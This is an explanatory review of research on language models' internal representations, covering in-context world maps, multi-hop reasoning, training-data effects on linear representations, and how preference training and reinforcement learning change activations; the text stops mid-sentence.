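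E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose three words form a line, A–B–C, and each activation is a single number. If A, B and C are at 0, 1 and 2, the two neighbouring pairs contribute 1 + 1 = 2. If B and C trade places, they contribute 4 + 1 = 5. Low energy therefore means that neighbours have similar activations. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly.

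Familiar meanings sometimes persisted. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual Monday-to-Sunday circle still dominated the activations. The new ring appeared in the next two most important directions, and with enough context the model still predicted valid neighbours on the new ring.

A map-like pattern in the activations doesn't prove that the model has inferred the map. Attention can add information about the previous word to each word's activation. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour on the map, so neighbouring words could end up with similar activations even if the model only tracks which words occur together.

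Park and colleagues did rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which the model repeats a neighbour as soon as it has seen the current word once before. If the list contains *l* words drawn at random from *n*, the chance that the current word is among them is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For 50 words, this is already about 64% after 50 draws. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then much faster. Slower or less reliable copying could still contribute. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) used prompts with two competing graphs and found both in the activations at once. Copying late-layer activations from another prompt almost completely transferred the preference the model had shown there for one graph, while steering with control directions failed. The paper concludes that the model probably infers structure and copies local transitions in parallel.

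### A map the model can't apply

In these experiments, the model only had to continue the list. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use the same map for other tasks. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They arranged the words in grids or lines of 16 or 25. For lines, the prompts listed random pairs of neighbours rather than a walk. The models' activations generally came to match the hidden arrangement, as Park and colleagues had found.

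The first experiment compared two kinds of prompt. In the prefilled condition, the researchers put the walk at the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the instruction condition, they put the walk in the user's message and asked the model for a valid next word. The models usually succeeded in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition, although only a few tokens separated the walk from the answer.

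Poorer encoding can't explain the difference. The activations matched the hidden arrangement about equally well in both conditions and, if anything, slightly better in the instruction condition. Longer walks didn't help. But copying is easier in the prefilled condition, because a model that continues a list can search directly for earlier occurrences of the last word. If formatting tokens come after that word, the model has to retrieve it first. Some of the success in the prefilled condition may therefore come from copying, which doesn't require a map.

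In the second experiment, the model was given the walk and then example pairs that followed a rule, such as linking each word to the one two places below it. It then had to apply the rule to a new word rather than just continue the list. Accuracy was generally poor, reaching only about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid for the one-step and two-step rules.

Even 40% is not much better than the 33% a model could get from a shortcut. For the one-step rule, the shortcut is to choose at random among the words seen next to the new word. For the two-step rule, the six example pairs in the prompt and the new word account for 13 of the 16 words, so the shortcut is to choose at random from the other three.

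The models did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. Some exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so they could learn the rule from the pairs when they had an explicit map. Lepori and colleagues then compared the activations for the same words in the walk and in the example pairs. The activations matched the grid in the walk, but matched it less well in the pairs, where the models needed to apply the map.

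Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. This is a well-documented case of information that is encoded but not used, though the evidence is indirect because they didn't edit the activations. It also shows that the first two causes can overlap, since, judging by the example pairs, much of the map was never encoded.

Four closed models from 2025 that write out long reasoning before they answer (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5) had partial success. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models had near-perfect accuracy when given the coordinates, so they too could learn the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. The grading was lenient, since a model could pass without placing any word correctly. Hints about the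 size of the grid and the type of rule improved the models' answers but still left errors.

### Solved problems bring the map into use

A reply from September 2026, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave models solved problems before the one they had to answer. Each had its own walk, example pairs and correct answer, with the words assigned to new places. Kohsei Matsutani and colleagues mainly tested Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used five arrangements, including three rectangular grids and a grid whose opposite edges joined.

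Accuracy on the two-step rule rose with the number of solved problems for every model and arrangement. It rose even when the solved problems used different arrangements from the final one. Lepori and colleagues had also tried giving models solved problems, without success, but they used only three and kept every word in the same place.

The solved problems changed the map's location in the activations but didn't make the map easier to read. On the 4-by-4 grid, a probe in layer 20 of the 4-billion-parameter model identified neighbouring words with an AUROC of 0.78 without solved problems and 0.76 with 16. Matsutani and colleagues measured the overlap between the directions that their probes used, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. In layer 36, the overlap was only 0.19 between the probes for zero and 16 solved problems, but 0.88 between those for 16 and 32. With solved problems,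 the activations for words in the example pairs also matched the grid better. Lepori and colleagues had found the map degraded in the activations for such words.

To test whether the models used the map, the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations for the words in the final walk, trained a new probe and repeated the process 20 times. As a control, they removed equally large components along random directions. The table shows the average fall in the log probability of the correct answer for the 4-billion-parameter model on the 4-by-4 grid. A fall of 0.1 means the probability is roughly 10% lower.

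| Prompt | Map directions removed | Random directions removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solved problems | 0.117 | 0.221 | −0.104 |
| 16 solved problems | 0.106 | 0.052 | 0.054 |

The difference rose by 0.158, so removing the map became more harmful relative to removing random directions. It rose in all 15 combinations of model and arrangement, and the increase was statistically significant in 12.

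This is causal evidence that solved problems increase the models' use of the map, but it is weaker than it seems. In the table, removing the map did slightly less harm with 16 solved problems than with none. The gap between removing the map and removing random directions grew because removing random directions became much less harmful, as it did in all 15 combinations. Removing the map became more harmful in only eight of them. The comparison with random directions is useful because a longer prompt may make a model more robust to any damage, but the result then depends on random damage being a good measure of that robustness. The edits also left much of the map readable, so they may underestimate how much the models rely on it.

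Models also learn from solved problems to take the shortcut of ruling out words that the prompt has already used. When the researchers shuffled the final walk, which destroys the map, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. Matsutani and colleagues accept that a large part of the improvement comes from elimination. Elimination can't explain all of the improvement, because when models chose one of the three remaining words, they were right more often than the third of the time expected from guessing.

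The evidence is clearer for newer closed models. With 32 solved problems in the prompt and no written reasoning, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy, and shuffling the walk clearly reduced that accuracy. So at least some current models can apply a hidden grid within a single pass through their layers if the prompt includes solved examples. Nobody outside the company can check whether GPT-6.1-Terra's activations change in the same way as Qwen3's.

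### When the middle fact comes too late

A model can also use the right information and still fail because it has no layers left. Researchers study this with two-step questions, such as "What is the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo?" The model has to get from Tokyo to Japan and from Japan to the yen. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes such a chain as

e₂ = r₁(r₀(e₀))

Here e₀ is Tokyo, r₀ maps a capital to its country, and r₁ maps a country to its currency. Japan, the intermediate answer, is called the bridge entity. The question doesn't mention Japan, and a model that answers immediately never writes it down.

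Models often fail two-step questions even when they answer each part correctly on its own. This is called the compositionality gap, a name that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper by Ofir Press and colleagues. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. For example, "Tokyo" and "yen" often occur together, so a model could connect them without identifying Japan.

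When models do take two steps, the bridge entity tends to appear in earlier layers and the final answer in later ones, according to research summarised in *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025). In Claude, swapping hidden concepts, such as "spider" for "ant", worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which fits this order.

The order matters because a transformer runs each layer only once per token. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and the feed-forward blocks that add facts about countries are in layers 5 to 20. If "Japan" appears in layer 8, later blocks can still add that its currency is the yen. If it appears in layer 22, those blocks have already run, so the model can no longer connect Japan to the yen, even though it has identified Japan and its weights store the fact about the currency.

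In 2024 Eden Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the layers in between processed it again. This corrected many of the wrong answers. The test was lenient, because an answer counted as corrected if any of the many possible pairs of layers worked. Still, the necessary knowledge must already have been in the model, since the researchers only moved its own activations.

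Some failures on two-step questions have other causes. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also cites evidence that upper layers often don't use a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved, which would mean that the representation has no effect rather than that it forms too late. In other cases, candidate answers compete in the upper layers, and the wrong one wins.

Each intermediate fact the model writes out gives it another pass through its layers. Once it has written "Japan", the new token goes through every layer from the beginning, so the blocks that store facts about Japan can act on it.

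Written reasoning can't supply a fact the model never stored, and a wrong intermediate step can cause errors in later steps. When Lepori and colleagues turned off written reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, its accuracy in the word-map tests often rose, sometimes sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when limited to 128 tokens of reasoning. The researchers speculate that Flash may do better when it has to rely on its activations instead of faulty written steps, but didn't test this.

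### The same maze in two formats

Written reasoning can also depend on how a prompt presents its information. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) tested four models on mazes from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9 cells. One format listed every pair of connected cells by their coordinates. The other drew the maze in rows of characters, with "#" for a wall and "." for an open path. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how many of the fifty 5-by-5 mazes they solved.

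| Model | List, direct answer | List, with reasoning | Characters, direct answer | Characters, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 34% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 78% | 0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 16% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 32% | 32% |

With the list, reasoning greatly improved the results of three of the models. This fits the idea that they had too few steps when answering directly, since a direct answer leaves no room to explore a dead end and turn back. With the characters, reasoning didn't help Gemini and left the other models at 32% or less. On 7-by-7 mazes, Gemini solved 80% with the list and 16% with the characters. GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference between the formats and didn't benefit from reasoning in either.

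The list may help because it states relations that the drawing leaves implicit. To find the ways out of a cell, a model can search the list for the cell's coordinates. In the drawing, it has to find the same column in the rows above and below, even though it receives the text as a single sequence of tokens. Stating coordinates also helped in the hidden-grid experiments, perhaps for the same reason.

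Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on format-specific methods and lack a robust spatial world model. The scoring may exaggerate the problem, because a path counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference solution, even though the mazes could have several routes. With reasoning, all four models scored between 26% and 34% on the character mazes, which may reflect a limit of the test rather than of each model. The formats also may not be fully equivalent. In the paper's example of a character maze, walls block both ways to the exit.

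Li and colleagues also asked the models four questions about distances in each maze, with the last repeating the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini usually worked out the answer again when the question was repeated, while Claude often referred to its earlier analysis. Li and colleagues treat the repeated work as a sign that models don't build up spatial knowledge, but a model may also repeat a calculation to check the answer. As they acknowledge, these tests examined only outputs, so the results can't show whether the models failed to encode the character mazes or encoded them but didn't use the encoding.

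### What explains the recent gains?

The models in the maze study date from 2025, and newer models have improved quickly on at least one test of unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover by acting. People can solve all of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that the best score by a frontier model rose from 0.50% in March (Claude Opus 4.6) to 30.16% in July (Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% in September (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

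The September score came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, 37 points higher, with a different harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The model was the same, so new knowledge in its parameters can't explain the difference. The likely cause is how the second harness managed the record of earlier observations and actions. If so, outside tools can compensate for much of what a model fails to keep track of by itself.

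The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain. Better training may have given newer models more useful representations or made the models better at applying them. Newer models may also write longer or more reliable reasoning. The smaller experiments show that each of these can matter. Stated coordinates helped with hidden grids, solved problems changed how models used their representations, and written reasoning helped with mazes. None of these experiments measured how much each factor contributed to the rise.

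Outside researchers can't probe these models for a map of a puzzle because the companies don't give them access to the activations. GPT-6.1-Terra's success without written reasoning suggests that more steps are not the whole explanation. But no comparable test exists for the closed models from 2025, which Lepori and colleagues tested without varied solved problems, so it isn't clear that newer models are better at this.

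Researchers could separate the explanations by giving an older and a newer model the same harness and varying how much reasoning each may write. If the older model catches up when it can write more, it mainly lacked reasoning steps. If the newer model leads even when both must answer immediately, the improvement lies in its representations or in the computation within its layers. To tell those two apart, researchers would need an open model that does well on the puzzles. They could then remove its internal map of a puzzle and test whether it still solves the puzzle.

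## How does training data shape the quality of representations?

Newer models differ from older ones in size and design as well as training data, so comparing them doesn't show what the data contributed. Researchers can learn more by training small models on text they control, or by counting what occurs in the few large training sets that are public. They want to know whether a model has stored a fact in a form it can use for more than repeating the sentence the fact came from.

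How a model represents a relation matters when it has to learn something new. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models had already learned, such as the one from a place to its continent, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned each model on the labels for some places, including Paris, and tested whether it gave the right labels for others, such as "crab" for Munich. The study covered 70 relations and 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

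The models did much better on relations whose answers a linear probe could read from the subject's activation before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controls for the model's recall of the facts, the frequency of the subjects in pretraining text and the size of the relation. Part of this is unsurprising, because the probe and the fine-tuned model are both trained on labelled examples and have to sort new places into the same groups. Still, a model may reliably reproduce a set of facts and be unable to use them in a new task.

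### How often two things occur together

A linear formula can map GPT-J's representation of a country to its capital, but not its representation of a company to its chief executive. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the reason in the training data. For about two dozen factual relations, they counted how often each subject and its object occurred together in the data for GPT-J and two 2024 OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. For OLMo, they could reconstruct the training batches and follow the counts through eight checkpoints, up to 2 trillion tokens.

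They judged each relation by how often an edit based on its linear formula worked, such as changing Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar. Success correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). On average, more than 90% of edits worked once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference, and relations that were common enough usually had a good linear formula by the first checkpoint, after about 2% of the training tokens.

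These thresholds are averages, and a relation can take a linear form below them. A model can also recall facts that have no good linear formula. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but only 44% of the edits worked. A star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

The link between co-occurrence and the success of linear formulas is weaker in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, where Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46. The correlation with the frequency of the object alone was higher, at 0.57. This isn't a strict replication, because they counted whole documents, used a somewhat different set of relations and measured how often a formula reproduced the model's answer rather than how often an edit worked.

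Neither study changed the data, so frequency may not be the cause. A pair that occurs 1,000 times probably also occurs in many different sentences, and it tends to concern well-known things. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing cause because it used synthetic data built so that true statements tended to occur with other true statements and false ones with false ones. A model can predict the second statement in such data better if it represents whether the first is true. A transformer with attention but no feed-forward blocks learned to encode truth linearly when trained on this data.

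Frequent co-occurrence also isn't enough for some model designs. The LSTM that failed to link words with scenes made small gains, and Wu and colleagues found that these followed the co-occurrence counts more and more closely.

### One wording or several

The clearest experiment on variety is in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A program wrote each person's biography with one sentence per attribute, such as "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms", choosing from about 50 templates.

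A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters was trained on the biographies of a group of people, then fine-tuned on questions about half of them. It was then tested on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were in its training data but about whom it had not been trained on any questions.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
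| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

With one fixed biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly and still fail nearly all the questions. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after training on each biography 1,350 times.

Sentence order matters because it determines which facts the model can use to predict the employer. In the fixed order, the employer comes fifth, after the birth date, birth city, university and field of study. The 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities give more than 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and city together identify almost everyone. The model can therefore predict "Meta Platforms" from them without connecting the employer to the name. A question that gives only the name lacks those clues. Shuffling the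 sentences sometimes puts the employer straight after the name, so the model has to predict it from the name alone.

Probes supported this explanation. In a model trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. In a model trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost always right from the first position tested, before any of the six facts had appeared in the text. Probes given only a person's name also did well when the model had been trained on the versions of the data that led to correct answers. So variety changed where the model stored a fact, as well as how often it answered correctly.

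Only some facts need several wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people to the training data with five varied biographies each, like celebrities with many articles about them, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities to attach such facts to names. Ordinary text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect, so the varied examples must resemble the facts that appear in only one wording.

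Allen-Zhu and Li report similar findings with up to 20 million people and a billion parameters, and note that Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in an already pretrained Llama-7B. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and also treats varied wording as necessary for models to do more than memorise.

But varied biographies weren't enough for a model trained to fill in blanks, as BERT is, which still did poorly on most of the facts. It could predict a missing state from the city next to it, so its predictions depended less on connecting either with the person. The biographies are also unusually hard to learn from because the facts are mostly independent. On the web, someone's language, birthplace and university are often related, so a model can infer one from another.

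### Learning in a different order

Experiments with the same biographies show that the timing of question training can matter. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy, even though each person had only one fixed biography. The model first learned the facts in the questions, then connected them with the biographies, and only later could answer questions about the other half. However, timing wasn't the only change, since questions made up 80% of the entries in the mixed data.

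Models tend to learn some things before others, even when developers don't plan an order. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used counts of short word sequences in the training text to predict how strongly small Pythia models would favour the correct answer to a fact at each stage of training. The predictions explained about 78% of the variation on new facts. In the two smallest models, single-word counts became less important during training, while counts of two- and three-word sequences became more important. Larger models may also go through a phase of compression. Neither finding shows that a different order would give a model better representations.

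*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes the "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, which holds that ordinary training tends to split a single concept into pieces that the network uses in different contexts. The hypothesis also holds that training tends to mix up things that should be independent, so that changing one changes the other. Ideally, the network would have a single representation of each concept, separate from the rest.

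Their main example is a pair of small networks that draw pictures of a skull that look identical. Each network takes the position of a pixel and computes its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which of 15 should be the parents of the next generation. For the second, the researchers gave a network of the same shape random weights and trained it to reproduce the picture by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors.

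Because the input is only a position, the researchers could display the response of every neuron as a picture of its own. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. A network can achieve this with a neuron that computes

g(x) = e^(−x²)

where x is the horizontal distance from the centre. Since g(−x) = g(x), everything computed from g is the same on both sides, and the network needs only one set of weights for both halves of the face. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the output.

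The difference appeared when the researchers changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, some changes opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. The researchers found the same contrast in two other pictures and when they varied many weights at once in random directions, so the contrast doesn't depend on looking at individual neurons.

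The bred skull inherited its symmetry from ancestors that didn't yet look like skulls, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that acquiring features in this order explains the network's better internals. But the networks also differ in other ways. The bred one started small and grew, and people chose its ancestors over many generations. They probably favoured networks whose offspring varied in sensible ways, which is close to what the researchers later measured by changing weights. An earlier study by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ruled out the breeding algorithm alone as the explanation. When they used the same algorithm to reproduce a finished picture directly, the resulting networks were larger and more complicated than the originals.

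The hypothesis is still a conjecture for language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but failed to replace every second word in a sentence. Such inconsistencies could come from separate mechanisms for the same task, or from one shared mechanism that receives worse input in some cases. Replacing words is also harder because the result may be ungrammatical.

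The skull network also had only one picture to learn, so a general idea of a face would not have helped it. Addition appears in a huge number of contexts in a language model's training data, which might lead the model to learn a single method. The researchers raise this possibility and suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether it learns symmetry. A more direct test would be to train two language models on the same text, one with arithmetic before calculus and one with the two mixed, and check whether the first reuses its arithmetic more.

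### Text written by models, and text left out

If varied wording helps, a developer can use another model to produce it. Allen-Zhu and Li made a second set of biographies with a 30-billion-parameter Llama model from 2023. When they added celebrities with five Llama-written biographies each, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. They recommend rewriting rare but important text this way before pretraining, and note that a small model is enough because the rewriting model doesn't need to have learned the facts.

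Rewriting can also add things that aren't true. The prompt for one invented woman gave only her name and the six facts, but Llama's biography added a husband, three children and a promotion in 2019. These additions were harmless because she doesn't exist, but a model trained on rewritten text about real people would learn any false additions too.

Language models can also get worse when they are trained repeatedly on model-written text. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a series of 125-million-parameter language models, each on text written by the previous one. Quality declined with each generation, and rare content tended to disappear first. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors stopped building up if they added each generation's text to the earlier data instead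 of replacing that data. Both studies measured the models' predictions, not their internal representations. Losing rare content would also affect representations if frequency in the training data helps determine whether they are linear.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did poorly on questions about this material, even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text, and showed no loss in other abilities. They could still use the information when it was in the prompt. Filtering can therefore keep facts out of a model's parameters, but this doesn't show that a cleaner dataset gives better-organised representations of what remains. The effect of adding images to the data is just as hard to isolate.

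### A model whose tokens have no fixed vectors

Language models can infer some structure from the text in front of them, without relying on what they have stored about particular words. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) measured how much by replacing each token's fixed vector with a random one, which stayed the same throughout a stretch of text and changed for the next. The model therefore had to work out the role of a letter such as "e" from where it recurred in that stretch. It gives "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability because both have the same pattern of repetition.

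In effect, the model has to solve a cipher while predicting the text. If π is a possible key, which says what letter each symbol stands for, the ideal prediction is

p(next | text) = Σ P(π | text) × p(next | text decoded with π)

with the sum running over all keys. At first every key is equally likely. Each new character then rules some of them out.

The researchers trained a 150-million-parameter transformer in this way on single characters. After 511 characters, its perplexity was 3.38, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.38 equally likely characters. An ordinary model of the same size reached 2.00. These perplexities correspond to 1.76 and 1.00 bits per character, compared with 7 bits for uniform guessing among the 128 possible characters. The model without fixed vectors therefore achieved about 87% of the ordinary model's improvement over uniform guessing.

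A probe trained on the model's activations could recover the cipher's key. Near the end of a 512-character text in a substitution cipher, the probe identified the letters with 99.6% precision. In one story, "z" replaced every "b", so Joe's "bat" became a "zat". The model's guesses for "z" soon narrowed to a few letters, including "h" for "hat" and "c" for "cat", and settled on "b" only near the end.

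The model still relied on general patterns of English stored in its parameters, such as which letters tend to follow each other, and the context only showed which symbol played which part. The task was also much harder with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, most of which occur once or not at all in 512 tokens. Huang and colleagues prove that a long enough text always closes the gap, but the length their proof requires grows slightly faster than the vocabulary. Going from 128 characters to 32,000 tokens would require a text at least 250 times as long.

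Doing without fixed vectors clearly helped with one task, looking up a symbol in a small table of random symbols in the prompt. With the larger vocabulary, the model was right 92% of the time, compared with 21% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. The model without fixed vectors could not rely on familiar tokens, so it had to learn to use the structure in the prompt. The researchers don't recommend this approach for practical use, because the prompt would have to define every word and fact the model needs.

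### Testing these claims on frontier models

The companies that build the largest models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how often a country and its capital occur together in it, in how many wordings or at what stage, or tell how much of it other models wrote. Merullo and colleagues partly worked around this by training a regression on OLMo-7B to estimate how often a name occurs in a model's training data from how well the linear formulas work. When they applied it to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of the names, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's probabilities and accuracy. Some errors were much larger, such as an estimate of 974,550 occurrences for the constellation Boötes, which had 2,817. The method also needs access to activations, so it can't be used on closed models.

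We therefore don't know whether larger models need fewer than 1,000 co-occurrences, whether they still need several wordings of a rare fact, or whether a better order of training would leave them with less fractured representations. A developer could answer much of this without publishing any data, by adding invented people to a large model's training text and varying how often each one appears, in how many wordings, how early in training, and whether a person or a model wrote the sentences. Since nobody else would have written about these people, any difference in what the model could do with their names would come from those choices.

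## What does human feedback change inside a model?

Most of the information in a model comes from its training text. Human feedback supplies much less, because a rater who picks the better of two answers provides at most one bit. Feedback can still change a model's behaviour a great deal by making some of the answers it could already write more likely. Recent studies have measured how post-training changes activations and weights, but most used verifiable rewards instead of human raters.

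### From paired answers to a trained model

Preference training usually starts with a model that has already learned from example answers. It then has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers, a and b, to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model whose scores, r, predict the raters' choices.
3. They train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

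The second step uses the formula

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater prefers a is 50%. If a scores 2 points higher, it is 88%.

The third step maximises

average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) is the new model's. KL is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and β sets how strongly it is penalized. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those the raters judged. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) uses an objective of this form for reinforcement learning in general, so r can also come from an automatic check.

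This problem has an exact solution. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on the new model, and it is best when π = π*. The ideal result is therefore the starting model with every answer reweighted by exp(r/β).

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B's reward is 2 points higher. With a penalty of β = 1, B's odds rise from 1/9 to e²/9, or about 0.82, so its probability is 45%. A weaker penalty of β = 0.5 would raise B's probability to 86%, while a stronger penalty of β = 2 would raise it to only 23%.

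Under the formula, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A transformer gives every answer some probability, so no answer is completely ruled out. But raising an answer from one in a billion to even odds would take a reward advantage of about 21 when β = 1. The model would also have to write that answer during training before anyone could reward it.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant that needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers can put this expression into the formula for raters' choices and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers.

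The reweighting formula describes a model's answers but not its activations, and networks with different internal representations can give the same answers. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Researchers therefore have to examine the model's internals to find out how it produces the new probabilities.

### Which studies involve human preferences?

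Human raters judge whole answers and may misjudge them, while an automatic check tests a single property. Results from training with one kind of reward may therefore not hold for the other.

Li and colleagues measured how widely a model's activations spread. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for individual features in the activations. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) compared weights.

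| Study | Example answers | Preferences | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Du and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| He and Cao | Yes | One public model | Some public models |

Li and colleagues describe DPO as training on human preferences. But preference datasets often include judgements by other language models, so even this study may be better evidence of how models learn from comparisons than of how they learn from people.

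### Do the activations spread out or contract?

Li and colleagues took the last-layer activation at the end of each of many texts and found the perpendicular directions along which these activations vary. If direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of the variance, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the variance, and about 2.6 when one direction has 70% and the other three have 10% each.

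Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B, through three stages of post-training. Effective rank rose while the model learned from example answers, rose again during DPO, and fell during training with verifiable rewards. They point out that DPO pushes preferred and rejected answers apart, much as some training methods for image models push different images apart. Those methods also tend to increase effective rank.

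The contraction came with less varied solutions. After 2,400 steps of training with verifiable rewards, the model did better than it had before this stage on a set of competition maths problems when given 16 tries at each, but worse when given 256. Reweighting can cause this. If training lowers the chance of solving a hard problem from 1% to 0.1% per try, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries falls from 92% to 23%.

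Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational. The training stages also used different data and came in a fixed order, so the contraction could be due to the maths problems rather than the reward. Effective rank also doesn't measure how useful a direction is. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the ten directions with the most variance hardly changed accuracy on science questions (97.0% to 96.6%), but keeping only those ten reduced it to 15.5%. We therefore can't tell from a change in effective rank whether the model has gained or lost any particular concept.

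### Many new features or few?

Shi and colleagues compared supervised training and reinforcement learning more directly, using the same starting models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and the same 47,000 maths problems for both. In supervised training, the models learned to reproduce complete solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own solutions and received a reward for a correct final answer. Shi and colleagues turned off the penalty for diverging from the starting model, so the reinforcement learning runs don't follow the reweighting formula exactly.

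Reinforcement learning preserved more of the models' other abilities than supervised training did. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on a test of common sense before training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after supervised training.

To compare the models' features, Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that handles two models at once. It has one shared list of features, but each feature has two vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activations. The score

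length of the new model's vector / sum of both lengths

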